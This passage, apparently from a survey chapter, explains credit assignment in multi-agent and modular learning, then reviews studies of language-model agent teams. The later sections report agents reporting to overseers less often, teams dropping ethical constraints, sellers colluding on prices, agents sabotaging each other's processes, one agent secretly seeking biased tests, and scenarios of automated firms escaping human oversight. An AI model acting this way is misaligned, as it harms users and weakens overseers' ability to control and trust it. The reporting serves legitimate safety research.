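Here G is the reward of the whole. Dᵢ makes the system factored because part i's action has no effect on the second term, so when part i changes its action, Dᵢ and G change by the same amount. The driver who leaves the new road would gain 28, which is what the group saves. Wolpert and Tumer call Dᵢ the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never lived.

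Suppose two robots can each visit one site. Site A is worth 10 and site B is worth 4, and each site pays out only once. One way to reward the robots is to split a site's worth equally between the robots that visit it. The table gives the rewards of robots 1 and 2 under both schemes:

| Robot 1, robot 2 | Total | Equal shares | Difference rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 10 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| A, B | 14 | 10, 4 | 10, 4 |
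| B, A | 14 | 4, 10 | 4, 10 |
| B, B | 4 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

With equal shares, both robots go to A. Each receives 5 there and would receive only 4 at B, so the total stays at 10. With difference rewards, a robot that shares A receives 10 − 10 = 0, because the other robot would have collected A anyway. Going to B earns it 14 − 10 = 4, so one robot moves and the total rises to 14. (The rewards don't determine which robot moves. If both leave A at once, they end up sharing B.)

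The proof requires the second term to leave out everything that part i influences. Suppose robot 2 always goes to whichever site robot 1 didn't choose, so the total is 14 whatever robot 1 does. If we remove only robot 1's own visit, its reward is 14 − 4 = 10 for going to A and 14 − 10 = 4 for going to B, so it earns more at A even though the total is the same. If we also remove robot 2's response, the reward is 14 in both cases. Wolpert and Tumer call the set of things that an action affects its *effect set*. In their routing experiments they could only estimate the effect set roughly, but the learners still almost always avoided Braess' paradox. Routing costs were up to 32% higher when each packet took its own lowest-cost path.

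Giving every part the reward of the whole also makes a system factored and is much simpler, but such a reward is hard to learn from. In a team of a hundred robots, one robot's reward would depend mostly on what the other 99 did, and subtracting the second term removes much of this noise. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2018), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Based On Team Reward*, describe another problem, the "lazy agent". Once one agent has learned something useful, a second agent's exploration gets in its way and lowers the team's reward, so the second agent learns to do nothing. They address this by using the team's reward to learn a separate value function for each agent, with the values adding up to the team's value.

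A system is factored when each part's gain is also the whole's gain. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, a factored system can't in general also free every part's reward from the noise of other parts' behaviour. The difference reward that comes closest takes what the whole earned and subtracts what it would have earned on average over the part's possible actions.

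### The cost of knowing what would have happened

Calculating an agent's difference reward requires knowing what would have happened without its action. For *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) built a simulator that can restore any moment of a fire and rerun it with different actions but the same random events. The agents are four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft, which fight a fire on a 64 × 64 grid. After each step, the simulator repeats the step without one agent's firefighting, and that agent's reward is the amount of burning its firefighting prevented.

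Moghaddasi kept the learning algorithm the same and changed only the reward. The burn score, which measures how long the average cell burned, was 26.6% with a shared reward and 20.9% with difference rewards. Difference rewards did better in all eight pairs of runs. They also did better in all eight against a simple local reward for treating cells on or next to the fire.

Most systems can't replay the past, so designers usually train a critic to predict the team's return for each action an agent might take. An agent's credit is the predicted return for the action it took minus the average predicted return over all the actions it could have taken. In the wildfire task, agents given this credit did no better than agents given the shared reward. Moghaddasi checked four trained critics against replays run to the end of the fire. The critics predicted the team's return well (with an R² of about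 0.9), but the credit they assigned was 9 to 42 times too large. They also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft.

A critic can predict the return well but compare actions badly, because chance affects a fire much more than one agent's choice does. An error that is small relative to the return can still be far larger than the difference in return between two actions. These critics, like the one in the actor-critic pair, also learn only from the action the agent took.

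Exact replay has limits too. Moghaddasi's training reward counts only the burning prevented in the current step, so it isn't aligned with the outcome of the whole fire. A fireline dug well ahead of the fire earns nothing for the land it saves later. Replaying to the end of the fire would fix this, but the results are noisy. For one agent, even 256 replays of each action didn't show which actions were better.

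### Arrangements that no single part can improve

The parts of a factored system can still get stuck when an improvement requires two of them to change together, as with the two agents that shared a payoff and both settled on 0. Suppose the two robots are earning a total of 14 at sites A and B when they discover site C, which is worth 20 but takes both of them to open. If only one goes to C, the total falls to 10 or 4, so neither has a reason to move alone.

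Moghaddasi mentions D++, a method for such cases that adds imagined copies of an agent and measures how the team's score changes. If the robot at B goes to C, the real score is 10, but an imagined copy beside it would raise that to 30. A reward based on this increase encourages the robot to go to C and wait. The system is then no longer factored, because the move lowers the team's score until the other robot follows.

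Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning*, settle for a guaranteed minimum chance that the whole system succeeds. In one of their examples, nine traffic lights have to keep congestion below a limit. Each light's controller learns to keep its own junction clear, assuming the neighbouring junctions are clear. This is circular, because if every junction is jammed, every controller has still met its requirement. Kazemi and colleagues therefore use induction. All the junctions start clear, and each controller has to keep its junction clear for one more step if its neighbours are clear now. Each controller trains against the worst neighbouring behaviour that this assumption allows. The local success rates then combine into a lower bound on the chance that the whole network succeeds, though the best joint policy might do much better.

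### A swarm with a council inside each robot

A small robot in a swarm can't replay events, and it observes only its nearest neighbours. *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (Shtossel and Kaminka, 2026) uses a difference reward that such a robot can estimate from its own experience. In the paper's simulations, 4 to 36 robots collect pucks and carry them to a base. The robots learn only which way to go when another robot comes too close. A robot's reward increases with the time it works after such an encounter, and decreases with the time it spent avoiding the collision and the estimated time other robots lost.

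Each robot is also a modular system, with eight range sensors around its body and a separate learner for each sensor. When any sensor detects a neighbour, all eight learners recommend a direction. A procedure called the *council* spreads each recommendation over nearby directions, adds up the results to form a linear pool, and draws a direction at random in proportion to the totals. All eight learners then receive the robot's reward, whether or not their recommendations helped. The design uses a difference reward to align each robot with the swarm, and a shared reward to align the learners with their robot.

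The council saves memory, which matters because some of these robots have only 2 kilobytes. Eight learners with two states each store 16 states in total, while a single learner using all the sensors would need 2⁸ = 256. If the sensors could also detect a neighbour's heading, the figures would be 72 and about 43 million.

Shtossel and Kaminka compared the council with a single learner that had all 256 states and with a fixed collision-avoidance procedure. With the base in the middle of the arena, all methods performed about equally with up to 12 robots, and the single learner did best in the most crowded conditions. With the base near a corner, the council matched the fixed procedure and beat the single learner when robots were few, but fell behind as the arena filled up. With two bases, the council did better than choosing directions at random but worse than the fixed procedure.

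Shtossel and Kaminka then replaced the difference reward with a selfish one that ignored the time other robots lost. The single learner did much worse, but the council did as well as before. The researchers have no explanation for this. The result shows that the council is robust, but it also raises doubt about whether the aligned reward was responsible for its performance.

### Modules that bid for control

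Chang and colleagues use an auction to align modules that compete for control. Each module can make one move, such as a single action or an option. In every state, all the modules bid, and the highest bidder makes its move and pays the second-highest bid. It then receives the reward from the environment, plus the discounted winning bid at the next step, as if it were selling the new state to the next module:

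profit = r + γ × (highest bid at the next step) − (second-highest bid now)

If every module bids the Q-value of its move for the whole system, the best move always wins. A second-price (Vickrey) auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, gives modules a reason to bid honestly. Suppose winning is worth 0.6 to a module. If the highest rival bid is 0.4, any bid above 0.4 wins at that price and earns the module 0.2. If the highest rival bid is 0.7, winning would lose it 0.1. A bid of 0.6 earns the gain in the first case and avoids the loss in the second, so no other bid can do better.

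When all bids are honest, the winner's profit is the value of its move minus the value of the best alternative. The system would lose the same amount if the winner dropped out for one step, so the auction produces a difference reward without anyone having to simulate what would have happened without the winner.

Bids also carry rewards back to earlier moves. If the last move of a task earns 0.8, its module bids 0.8, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the module before it can expect 0.72 for reaching that state. Chang and colleagues prove that if each module's payoff for winning is set to the correct Q-value, honest bidding is the best strategy whatever the others do. When payoffs depend on later bids instead, honest bidding is only a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no module can gain by changing its bids while the others keep theirs.

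The previous module receives the highest bid, but the winner pays only the second-highest. A winner can therefore overbid without paying more, which makes the previous move look more valuable than it was. Chang and colleagues prevent this by giving each module a clone with the same move. The two highest bids are then equal, so the winner pays exactly what the previous module receives. In a test where the system had to move along a chain of six states to reach a reward, none of the versions without clones found the best policy.

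The theorem guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but bad ones can exist too. Suppose one module's move is worth 1 and another's is worth 2, and the worse module bids 100 while the better one bids 0. The worse module wins, pays nothing and gains 1. The better module would have to pay 100 to win, so neither has a reason to change its bid. Chang and colleagues expect clones to help by adding competition. But with two copies of each module, the system is still in equilibrium if one copy of the worse module bids 100 and the other three modules bid 0.

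Auctions can also make it easier to adapt to a new task. In *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) trained an auction system and PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on a three-step task, then changed the best action for the last step only. The two had learned the original task about equally fast, but the auction system adapted to the change 13.9 times as efficiently. The researchers attribute this to the independent feedback each module gets in the auction, which allows the last step to be corrected without disturbing what the system has learned about the others.

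### Learning a local reward for each part of a pipeline

The quality of an intermediate text in a language-model pipeline is often unclear until the pipeline finishes. *OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) learns a local reward for each component from the component's effect on the final result. It runs the pipeline up to the component and samples two different outputs, then runs the rest of the pipeline several times from each one and compares the average final scores. A reward model learns from many such pairs to give the better output a higher score. It can then score new outputs without running the rest of the pipeline.

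Wu and colleagues define local-global alignment to mean that an output with at least as high a local reward as another also leads to at least as high an expected final score. Each component can then be optimized for its local reward by whatever method suits it, such as rewriting a prompt, training a model's weights or switching models.

These rewards go out of date when other components change. Suppose a search component feeds documents to a writing model that handles long inputs poorly, so the search component's local reward favours short lists. If training makes the writing model better at handling long inputs, longer lists may become more useful, but the old reward will still penalise them. When a component changes, those further along the pipeline also start to receive inputs unlike those their reward models were trained on. Wu and colleagues therefore collect a small batch of new comparisons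 after every change and update the reward models. They also reject any change that doesn't improve the final score on a small validation set.

They tested Optimas on five pipelines and compared it with several other ways of optimising them. DSPy and TextGrad improve prompts, LLMSelector chooses a model for each component, and REINFORCE trains on the final reward:

| Task | Before optimisation | Best other method | Optimas |
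|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation (accuracy) | 21.2 | 21.9 (REINFORCE) | 24.2 |
| Medical questions (accuracy) | 57.5 | 67.9 (LLMSelector) | 69.1 |
| Biomedical search (rank of the right result) | 40.7 | 41.4 (DSPy) | 50.5 |
| Multi-step questions (overlap with the right answer) | 33.8 | 44.9 (DSPy) | 50.5 |
| Writing code (pass rate) | 36.7 | 35.7 (TextGrad) | 38.9 |

Wu and colleagues report that Optimas improves on the best baseline by an average of 11.92%. But for product recommendation and code, they didn't compare it with the highest competing score, and doing so reduces the average to about 10.6%. Optimas was still the only method that improved all five pipelines.

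The learned rewards are only approximately aligned with the final score. Between two outputs, the one with the better expected final score got the higher reward 78% of the time on average, ranging from 65% for medical questions to 91% for code. GPT-4o, prompted with 20 examples to act as a judge, was right about 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

A local reward aligned with the final score also inherits that score's quirks. The score for multi-step questions penalises extra words, so the learned local reward favoured short answers, and the optimised prompt limited their length. Wu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the process converges to a pipeline that no change to a single component can improve. As with the robots at A and B, changing two components together may still improve it.

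### Training every part on the final output

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO*, do without local rewards. Their method, SysDPO, extends *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which takes pairs of outputs and trains a model to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In a pipeline, the probability of a complete run is the product of the probabilities at each stage. If a language model writes a caption y for a request x, and an image model then draws an image z, this is

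p(y, z | x) = p₁(y | x) × p₂(z | y)

The logarithm of this product is a sum with one term for each model, so a preference between two final images can train both models at once. If the data contain only final outputs, a variant of the method samples a few likely intermediate outputs.

In their first test, a user asks for three images in which some quality increases step by step, such as a cat that gets angrier. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model writes the captions and Stable Diffusion draws the images. A program measures the quality in each image and checks the order:

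| Training | Images in the right order |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Image model only | 38% |
| Language model only | 65% |
| None, but choosing the best of four attempts | 67% |
| Both models together | 73% |

In another test, one small language model drafted an answer and another revised it. An automatic judge compared the results with those of the same pipeline before training. The pipeline won 66.4% of comparisons when its models were trained jointly and 57.3% when they were trained separately, a difference of about 18 of the 193 test questions. Separate training probably helped less because it taught both models to write good answers, though the drafting model only needs to write something the other can improve.

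Like option-critic, SysDPO trains every part on one objective. Optimas keeps the rewards separate, which lets components train without running the whole pipeline each time. The two methods were tested on different tasks, so these results don't show which works better.

### Credit in teams of language models

Several methods from 2026 give each language model in a team its own reward. In *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), a planner assigns work to other models. Each worker's reward includes a difference reward, which is the accuracy of the result minus the accuracy with that worker's contribution masked out. The planner receives credit based on the average of these differences, with negative ones counted as zero. This credit is therefore the same whether a worker spoils a correct answer or does nothing.

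*Who Deserves the Reward?* presents the workers' credit as an approximation of the *Shapley value*, which averages a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could join the team. In the two-site example, though, the exact Shapley value would be a worse choice. When both robots are at A, the first to join contributes 10 and the other contributes nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 5. A robot that moves to B has a value of 4. These are the equal shares that kept both robots at A, so the Shapley value isn't factored, even though it divides the total fairly. The computation needed to sample it also grows combinatorially with team size, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026).

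Masking causes a separate problem. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several agents each cover a region of a medical image, and a final agent combines their work into a report. Masking one agent's output gives the final agent a kind of input it doesn't usually get, so the difference in the result depends partly on how well the final agent handles the missing output.

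Another approach is to have a language model judge each contribution. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026) uses a coach model that scores every action of every agent, even on tasks without a supplied answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), another survey, describes a method called QLLM in which a language model writes a program to calculate each agent's credit. GPT-4o did no better than chance as a judge in Wu and colleagues' tests, so designers would benefit from checking such scores against final results.

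Some researchers give modules a shared reward instead of dividing the credit among them. *MRC-MMAgent* (2026) defines separate rewards for accuracy, validity and correction, but combines them before training, so the solver and the inspector that checks its work learn from the same total. The paper argues that giving credit only to selected roles changes what the whole system optimises.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) takes this furthest. Its teams consist of a "CEO" and up to eight specialists, all running on the same 120-billion-parameter model, and everything any member writes receives the same credit, based on the team's result. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks not used in training rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The teams also developed roles that had no separate reward. In software projects, the share of specialists hired to lead others rose from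 about 1% to 11%.

Sharing one model may be part of the reason this works. A training step changes all the agents at once, so the team isn't limited to improvements that one agent can make alone. Difference rewards would also take a lot of computation here, because some episodes last more than five hours, and replaying one without each of nine agents in turn would mean running it ten times. But a shared reward aligns the agents only with what it measures, which here was success at the task. As training went on, the agents reported to human overseers less often in two of three safety scenarios.

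## Do teams of language-model agents acquire goals that no member was given?

Most teams of language-model agents consist of finished models that didn't train together, unlike the Avalon-M1 teams. Their builders give each model written instructions and some tools, and let the models exchange messages. The members have no separate rewards, but their instructions may conflict, and each member usually sees only part of the work. People disagree about whether such a team can come to pursue a goal that appears in no member's instructions.

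### Services without a common goal

One view is that even very capable AI systems need not have a system-level goal. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects to picturing advanced AI as a single mind that maximises utility, and proposes "comprehensive AI services" instead. Sotala (2020) relays a definition of a service as an AI system that delivers a limited result for some task with limited time and resources. Superhuman translation would count, even though it requires detailed knowledge of the world. In his slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler argues that a system that can automatically develop new services already amounts to general intelligence.

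In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo summarises Drexler's reasons for expecting no overall goal. The first is that each service is specialised and concerned only with its current task. The second is that a rational agent can be described as maximising a utility function, but a group of rational agents need not be, because its members can compete with or criticise each other. In the pizza committee, for example, both members have utility functions, but their vetoes leave the committee with incomplete preferences.

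Ngo doubts that the services would stay separate, because many tasks don't split neatly. Writing a commentary on Drexler's ideas, for instance, meant keeping an overall impression of them in mind and revising it, and it is hard to see how several services would share that work. Modules might still be useful, but Ngo expects systems that learn their own internal divisions to outperform systems whose divisions people have to specify or understand. Merging services may also be more efficient if many of them need similar abilities.

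Ngo's other main objection concerns the overseer that combines the services. An overseer that could combine them for any new task would need to understand the world broadly and carry out long plans. If it had a goal, it could use the services to pursue that goal. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from limited services too, in which case they disagree about how well it could compete with a unified overseer. Companies would also have reasons to remove people from the process and give the combined system an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous.

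In both scenarios, the whole system's goal comes from someone who assigned it or from one powerful part that has it, much as the rabbit's goal came from an arbitrator with its own reward. Neither scenario requires a goal to arise from interactions among parts that lack it.

### Outcomes that nobody chose

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes how a network of companies could keep moving towards an outcome that none of them chose. In the main story, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that automate less fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, until they form a "production web" that can run without people. Each company roughly maximises production in its own industry, and together they eventually use up resources that humans need to survive. In a second version, companies automate engineering before management,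 with the same result.

Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. It doesn't matter who walks in front. In the production web, competition keeps the process going in the same way. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, says that roles and market structure explain such a process better than the choices of particular firms do.

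A commenter on the post asked why a company whose AI served its shareholders would value production for its own sake, since it could produce as efficiently as its rivals and then give the proceeds to the shareholders. Critch replied that a board might tell its automated chief executive to check in less often because the checks were slowing the company down. Every board would prefer that all of them slowed down, but they would fail to agree to do so. Critch and the commenter disagree partly about how much a company would lose by continuing to look after people's interests.

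Critch decided not to treat these processes as agents because he thought it would cause more confusion than it was worth. The traffic in Braess' paradox supports this choice. A driver who leaves the new road has a reason to go back, so the pattern is robust, and it doesn't matter which two drivers use that road. But if someone closes the new road, the delays fall and no driver tries to restore them, so delay is not the traffic's goal.

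*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists unintended collective agents among the risks and distinguishes a group's new abilities from its new goals. It describes an experiment that combined a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model that has fewer restrictions. Together they produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for either model alone. The combination created a new ability, but the user supplied the goal. The paper's example of a new goal is hypothetical: agents come to rely on each other so heavily that the group acts to preserve itself, though no member would do so alone. Hammond and colleagues knew of no actual example among advanced AI agents.

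They also warn that aligned agents with very similar objectives can still produce disastrous results together. *Institutional AI* (2026) likewise argues that a group of safe agents is not necessarily safe. Both claims can be true even if the group itself has no goal.

### Teams that share a task

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model. The teams acted as a consultancy answering a client's request in ten tasks and as a software team in two. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than the single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. In a blind comparison, human raters gave the teams' consulting proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1 and the single agents' proposals 0.72.

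The transcripts suggest two causes. Managers split the work into narrow subtasks and often left the ethical constraints out of the descriptions. Members who objected also had little effect. Some agents in the consultancy emailed their concerns, but the others ignored these agents and later stopped writing to them. If a member refused to take part, the rest finished the proposal without it.

This group is robust in the same way as the people walking to the restaurant, since it keeps working on the proposal when a member drops out. However, the goal wasn't new, because the client had asked for a proposal. The team had lost a constraint that the single agent kept.

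The difference also depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared for the consulting tasks and one software task, but stayed the same size for the other software task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent difference with two OpenAI models.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied the two software tasks more closely, using five Claude models. Each team had a manager and eight coders who couldn't message each other. In one task, the team had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to treat at least 95% of the patients who had sepsis, and the business goal was to keep the average cost per patient below about $1,000. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500.

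The goals conflict in both tasks. In one, 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating 27 of them and nobody else brings the average cost to $1,445, which is over budget. The budget allows only 14 treatments, so a program that stayed within it would miss at least half of the cases. The other task was to recommend 50 news articles, and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation.

The table gives each team's average safety score minus that of a single agent running on the same model, in percentage points. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases treated or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The "improved" team had a safety lead and a written safety specification.

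| Model | Sepsis, basic team | Sepsis, improved team | News, basic team | News, improved team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | +25 | −3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −7 | −17 | −1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | +1 | −12 | −8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | +18 | −14 | −2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 | +6 | −15 | −4 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so how a model behaves alone is a poor guide to how it behaves in a team.

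The sepsis scores alone don't show whether the teams had adopted saving money as their goal or were just careless, because a program that treats fewer patients costs less whatever the reason. The transcripts are more informative. Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model check them for whether any agent in each run tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was failing patients, and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than basic teams, but only 4 points higher after adjusting for these three behaviours.

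The researchers attribute most of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term psychologists use for bystanders who each leave an emergency to someone else. The coders kept to their own modules. Some never ran the whole program, and some saw that it was missing patients but treated the problem as outside their job. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

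One of the eight coders served as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any file. Having a safety lead was the most effective single measure overall, though its effect varied across models and tasks. The safety specification helped less and apparently worked differently, making agents more cautious in their own decisions without making them test the program more often. Using both measures together was the most reliable.

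These results are better evidence that the team lacked a goal than that it acquired a new one. Nobody in the basic team was responsible for the safety of the whole program, and giving one member that responsibility often restored safety. If the group had been pursuing low costs, the other members would probably have resisted the lead's changes or compensated for them, but Srinivasan and colleagues don't report either.

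The researchers randomly assigned each run's arrangement but did not control whether its agents tested the program or noticed problems, so the 84% reduction in the gap doesn't prove that these behaviours caused the gap. In the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant, so that gap is still largely unexplained. Agents in the news task noticed harm in about 7% of basic team runs, compared with 27% for sepsis.

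### Agents that serve different people

The agents in those teams at least shared a task. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents whose users had separate requests and no common goal. Their 77 scenarios cover four kinds of shared resource: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, and a queue for adding code to a project before a deadline. In each scenario, they compared a single agent that served everyone with a team that had one agent per user and whose agents could message each other.

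For the budget and the queue, the table shows the value achieved as a share of the best possible. For the clinic, it shows the share of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while rebooking the patient who lost the slot.

| Resource | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
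| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured one user's explicit request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as the team did.

A team with a low score might still be coordinating well toward another goal, such as equal shares for all users. Opus 5 did spread the benefits of the computing budget more evenly than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models. But larger teams did worse especially when they spent tokens on jobs that never finished, which helps nobody. Many agents also did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen.

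Many of the failures with group orders can be explained even more simply, by messages that arrived too late, without any conflict between goals. In at least 94% of the completed runs, the user's request was sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47–67%. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% without the rule.

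In the clinic, Opus 5 agents did worse when they could message each other, scoring 69.5% against 81.0% for agents that could not, in the runs that allowed a comparison. The agents without messaging still shared patient notes. The messaging team's score rose to 95.3%, above the single agent's, when every agent was told to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call.

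For the computing budget, the researchers added a team lead that had no jobs of its own and was told to create as much total value as possible. This improved teams of every size, and teams of four or eight users then did better than the single agent. The lead is like an arbitrator with its own reward. The team has a goal that none of its users asked for, but its designers wrote that goal into the lead's instructions.

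In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) expect similar trouble wherever competent assistants each serve their own user in a social dilemma, a situation where everyone ends up worse off if each person does what is best for themselves.

An experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows that a group's result can reveal little about its members' preferences. Groups of nine agents had to divide their requests between services. In one condition, all the agents in a group received the same number in their prompts, and in the other they received different numbers. Both conditions used the same full set of prompts, grouped differently. In two models, the agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions, but the groups' results differed markedly.

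An invented extreme case shows how this can happen. Suppose each of nine agents chooses service A two-thirds of the time. If they choose independently, about six will usually go to A. If they all react identically to a shared number, either all nine go to A or none do. The average is six in both cases, but the second group overloads one service every time. An observer might think the two groups had different goals.

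### Where a group goal looks most plausible

Anthropic's researchers report several experiments in which agents acted together more purposefully. In one, described in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents sold the same product, each with the aim of maximising its own profit. Buyers in this kind of market choose the lowest price, so competition should push prices down towards cost. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched each other's prices to the penny without any channel, by reading the public listings.

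The sellers behaved much as if they had been told to maximise their total profit, though none had that instruction. This is the best candidate for a group goal in these experiments, but self-interest is enough to explain it. All the sellers paid the same wholesale price, so a high common price was good for each of them as well as for the group. Lowering one seller's costs would separate the two explanations. A group that maximised total profit would let that seller make all the sales, while self-interested sellers would give up their sales only if they got something in return.

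In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a model had to convert the same program into three different languages, and none knew at first about the others. Each model had 120 four-hour runs. The agents assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They locked each other out, killed each other's processes and disguised their own programs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

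In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the dispute with a tournament to find which programming language performed best. The losers gave up their users' instructions and accepted the winner's version. This resembles the contract between John and David, except that here the agents negotiated the arrangement themselves. The group acquired a decision rule that nobody had given it, but its members did not acquire a common goal. The agent working in Rust privately looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

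Groups can also appear unified because their members are copies of the same model. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) presented such copies with 8,511 conflicts over which agent should take which target. For five of the seven models, the copies reached the same resolution on the first try more than 90% of the time, without discussing it. This agreement is useful for a team, but it doesn't show a shared purpose, because identical systems can agree without having one.

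The same similarity can be harmful. When Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity, they all flooded it with requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Similarity also doesn't guarantee a coherent result. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) describes 25 agents that were told to do something together on a shared canvas, each drawing on its own part. Each agent produced an orderly pattern and explained it at length, but the canvas as a whole had no common form.

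*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists new collective goals among the risks of agent populations and cites research in which such populations developed shared conventions and strong collective biases. A convention can belong to the group, because it may not exist in any member beforehand, but it isn't a goal. Everyone in a country may drive on the left, and the practice may continue as drivers come and go, without driving on the left being a goal of the country.

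### Instructions are not rewards

Giving agents different instructions differs from training modules on different rewards. *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (2026) points out that a reinforcement learner's reward shapes every update to it, and that language-model agents working from prompts have nothing equivalent. A trained model interprets its instructions in light of its earlier training. A consultant agent can refuse an instruction it considers unethical, and a coder agent can leave a fault alone because it is a colleague's responsibility, but FindFood can't do either. Two copies of Claude also share most of their dispositions whatever their instructions, while FindFood and AvoidWolf share only the rabbit they control.

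The finding about missing responsibility applies best to separately rewarded modules. If no module's reward covers some effect of the whole system, no module is trained to prevent it. In the two-room maze, for example, Exit's reward did not cover the rest of the route, so its module was not trained to use the better door. The remedy applies only in part. A designer can add a safety lead to a team of language models by writing a few sentences, but the modules of a trained system would usually need a new reward and more training. Findings about ignored emails, deference to colleagues and truces depend on language and probably don't apply to simple modules.

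Reward-trained modules can also keep adjusting to each other over thousands of updates, which most of these teams can't do. This is how an actor and a critic come to maximise the task's reward. The language-model agents in these experiments adapted only within a single run, so their lack of a clear group goal doesn't show what would happen if such agents were trained together on separate rewards.

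Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying their definition of a collective agent to teams of language models. This requires deciding what counts as adapting. Once trained, a language model always responds to a given text with the same probabilities, so in one sense its policy is fixed. A group of parts with fixed policies can't be a non-trivial agent if the simpler model keeps their observations separate. But a language model may act differently when told that the rules have changed. If that message counts as an observation, the model's policy hasn't changed. If it counts as part of the new rules, the policy has adapted, and the theorem no longer rules out a collective agent.

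## How can a goal be measured from behaviour?

Applying Jørgensen and colleagues' definition of a collective agent requires a causal model of the system and its parts, but often an observer has only a record of what the system did in each situation. *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses such a record to search for a reward that the observed policy would maximise.

The basic difficulty is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, credit Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng with the result that a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour. Ruling out constant rewards still leaves a wide choice. Suppose an observer sees the rabbit go east in the original table of four moves. The observer knows the values that FindFood and AvoidWolf give to each move, and wants to find the weight w that the rabbit gives to AvoidWolf. East beats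 north if

0.5 + 0.4w > 0.8 − 0.6w

which is true when w is above 0.3. The same comparison with south requires w to be below 2. So a rabbit that gives AvoidWolf half the weight of FindFood and one that gives it one and a half times the weight make the same move.

Mistakes add to the ambiguity. If the rabbit goes north once, it may be hungrier than the observer thought, or it may have chosen badly. Early methods assumed that behaviour was optimal. As Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, later methods use a model of imperfect behaviour, but they can give misleading results if that model is inaccurate.

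Inverse reinforcement learning finds the goals that best fit a system's behaviour. It will find a reward even for a falling stone, so its results don't show whether describing the system by a goal is useful.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation. A *device* maps inputs directly to outputs, like a rule for turning at walls. An *agent* has a goal and chooses actions that serve it. The observer starts by giving each kind of explanation a probability of one half, then updates by Bayes' rule:

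P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

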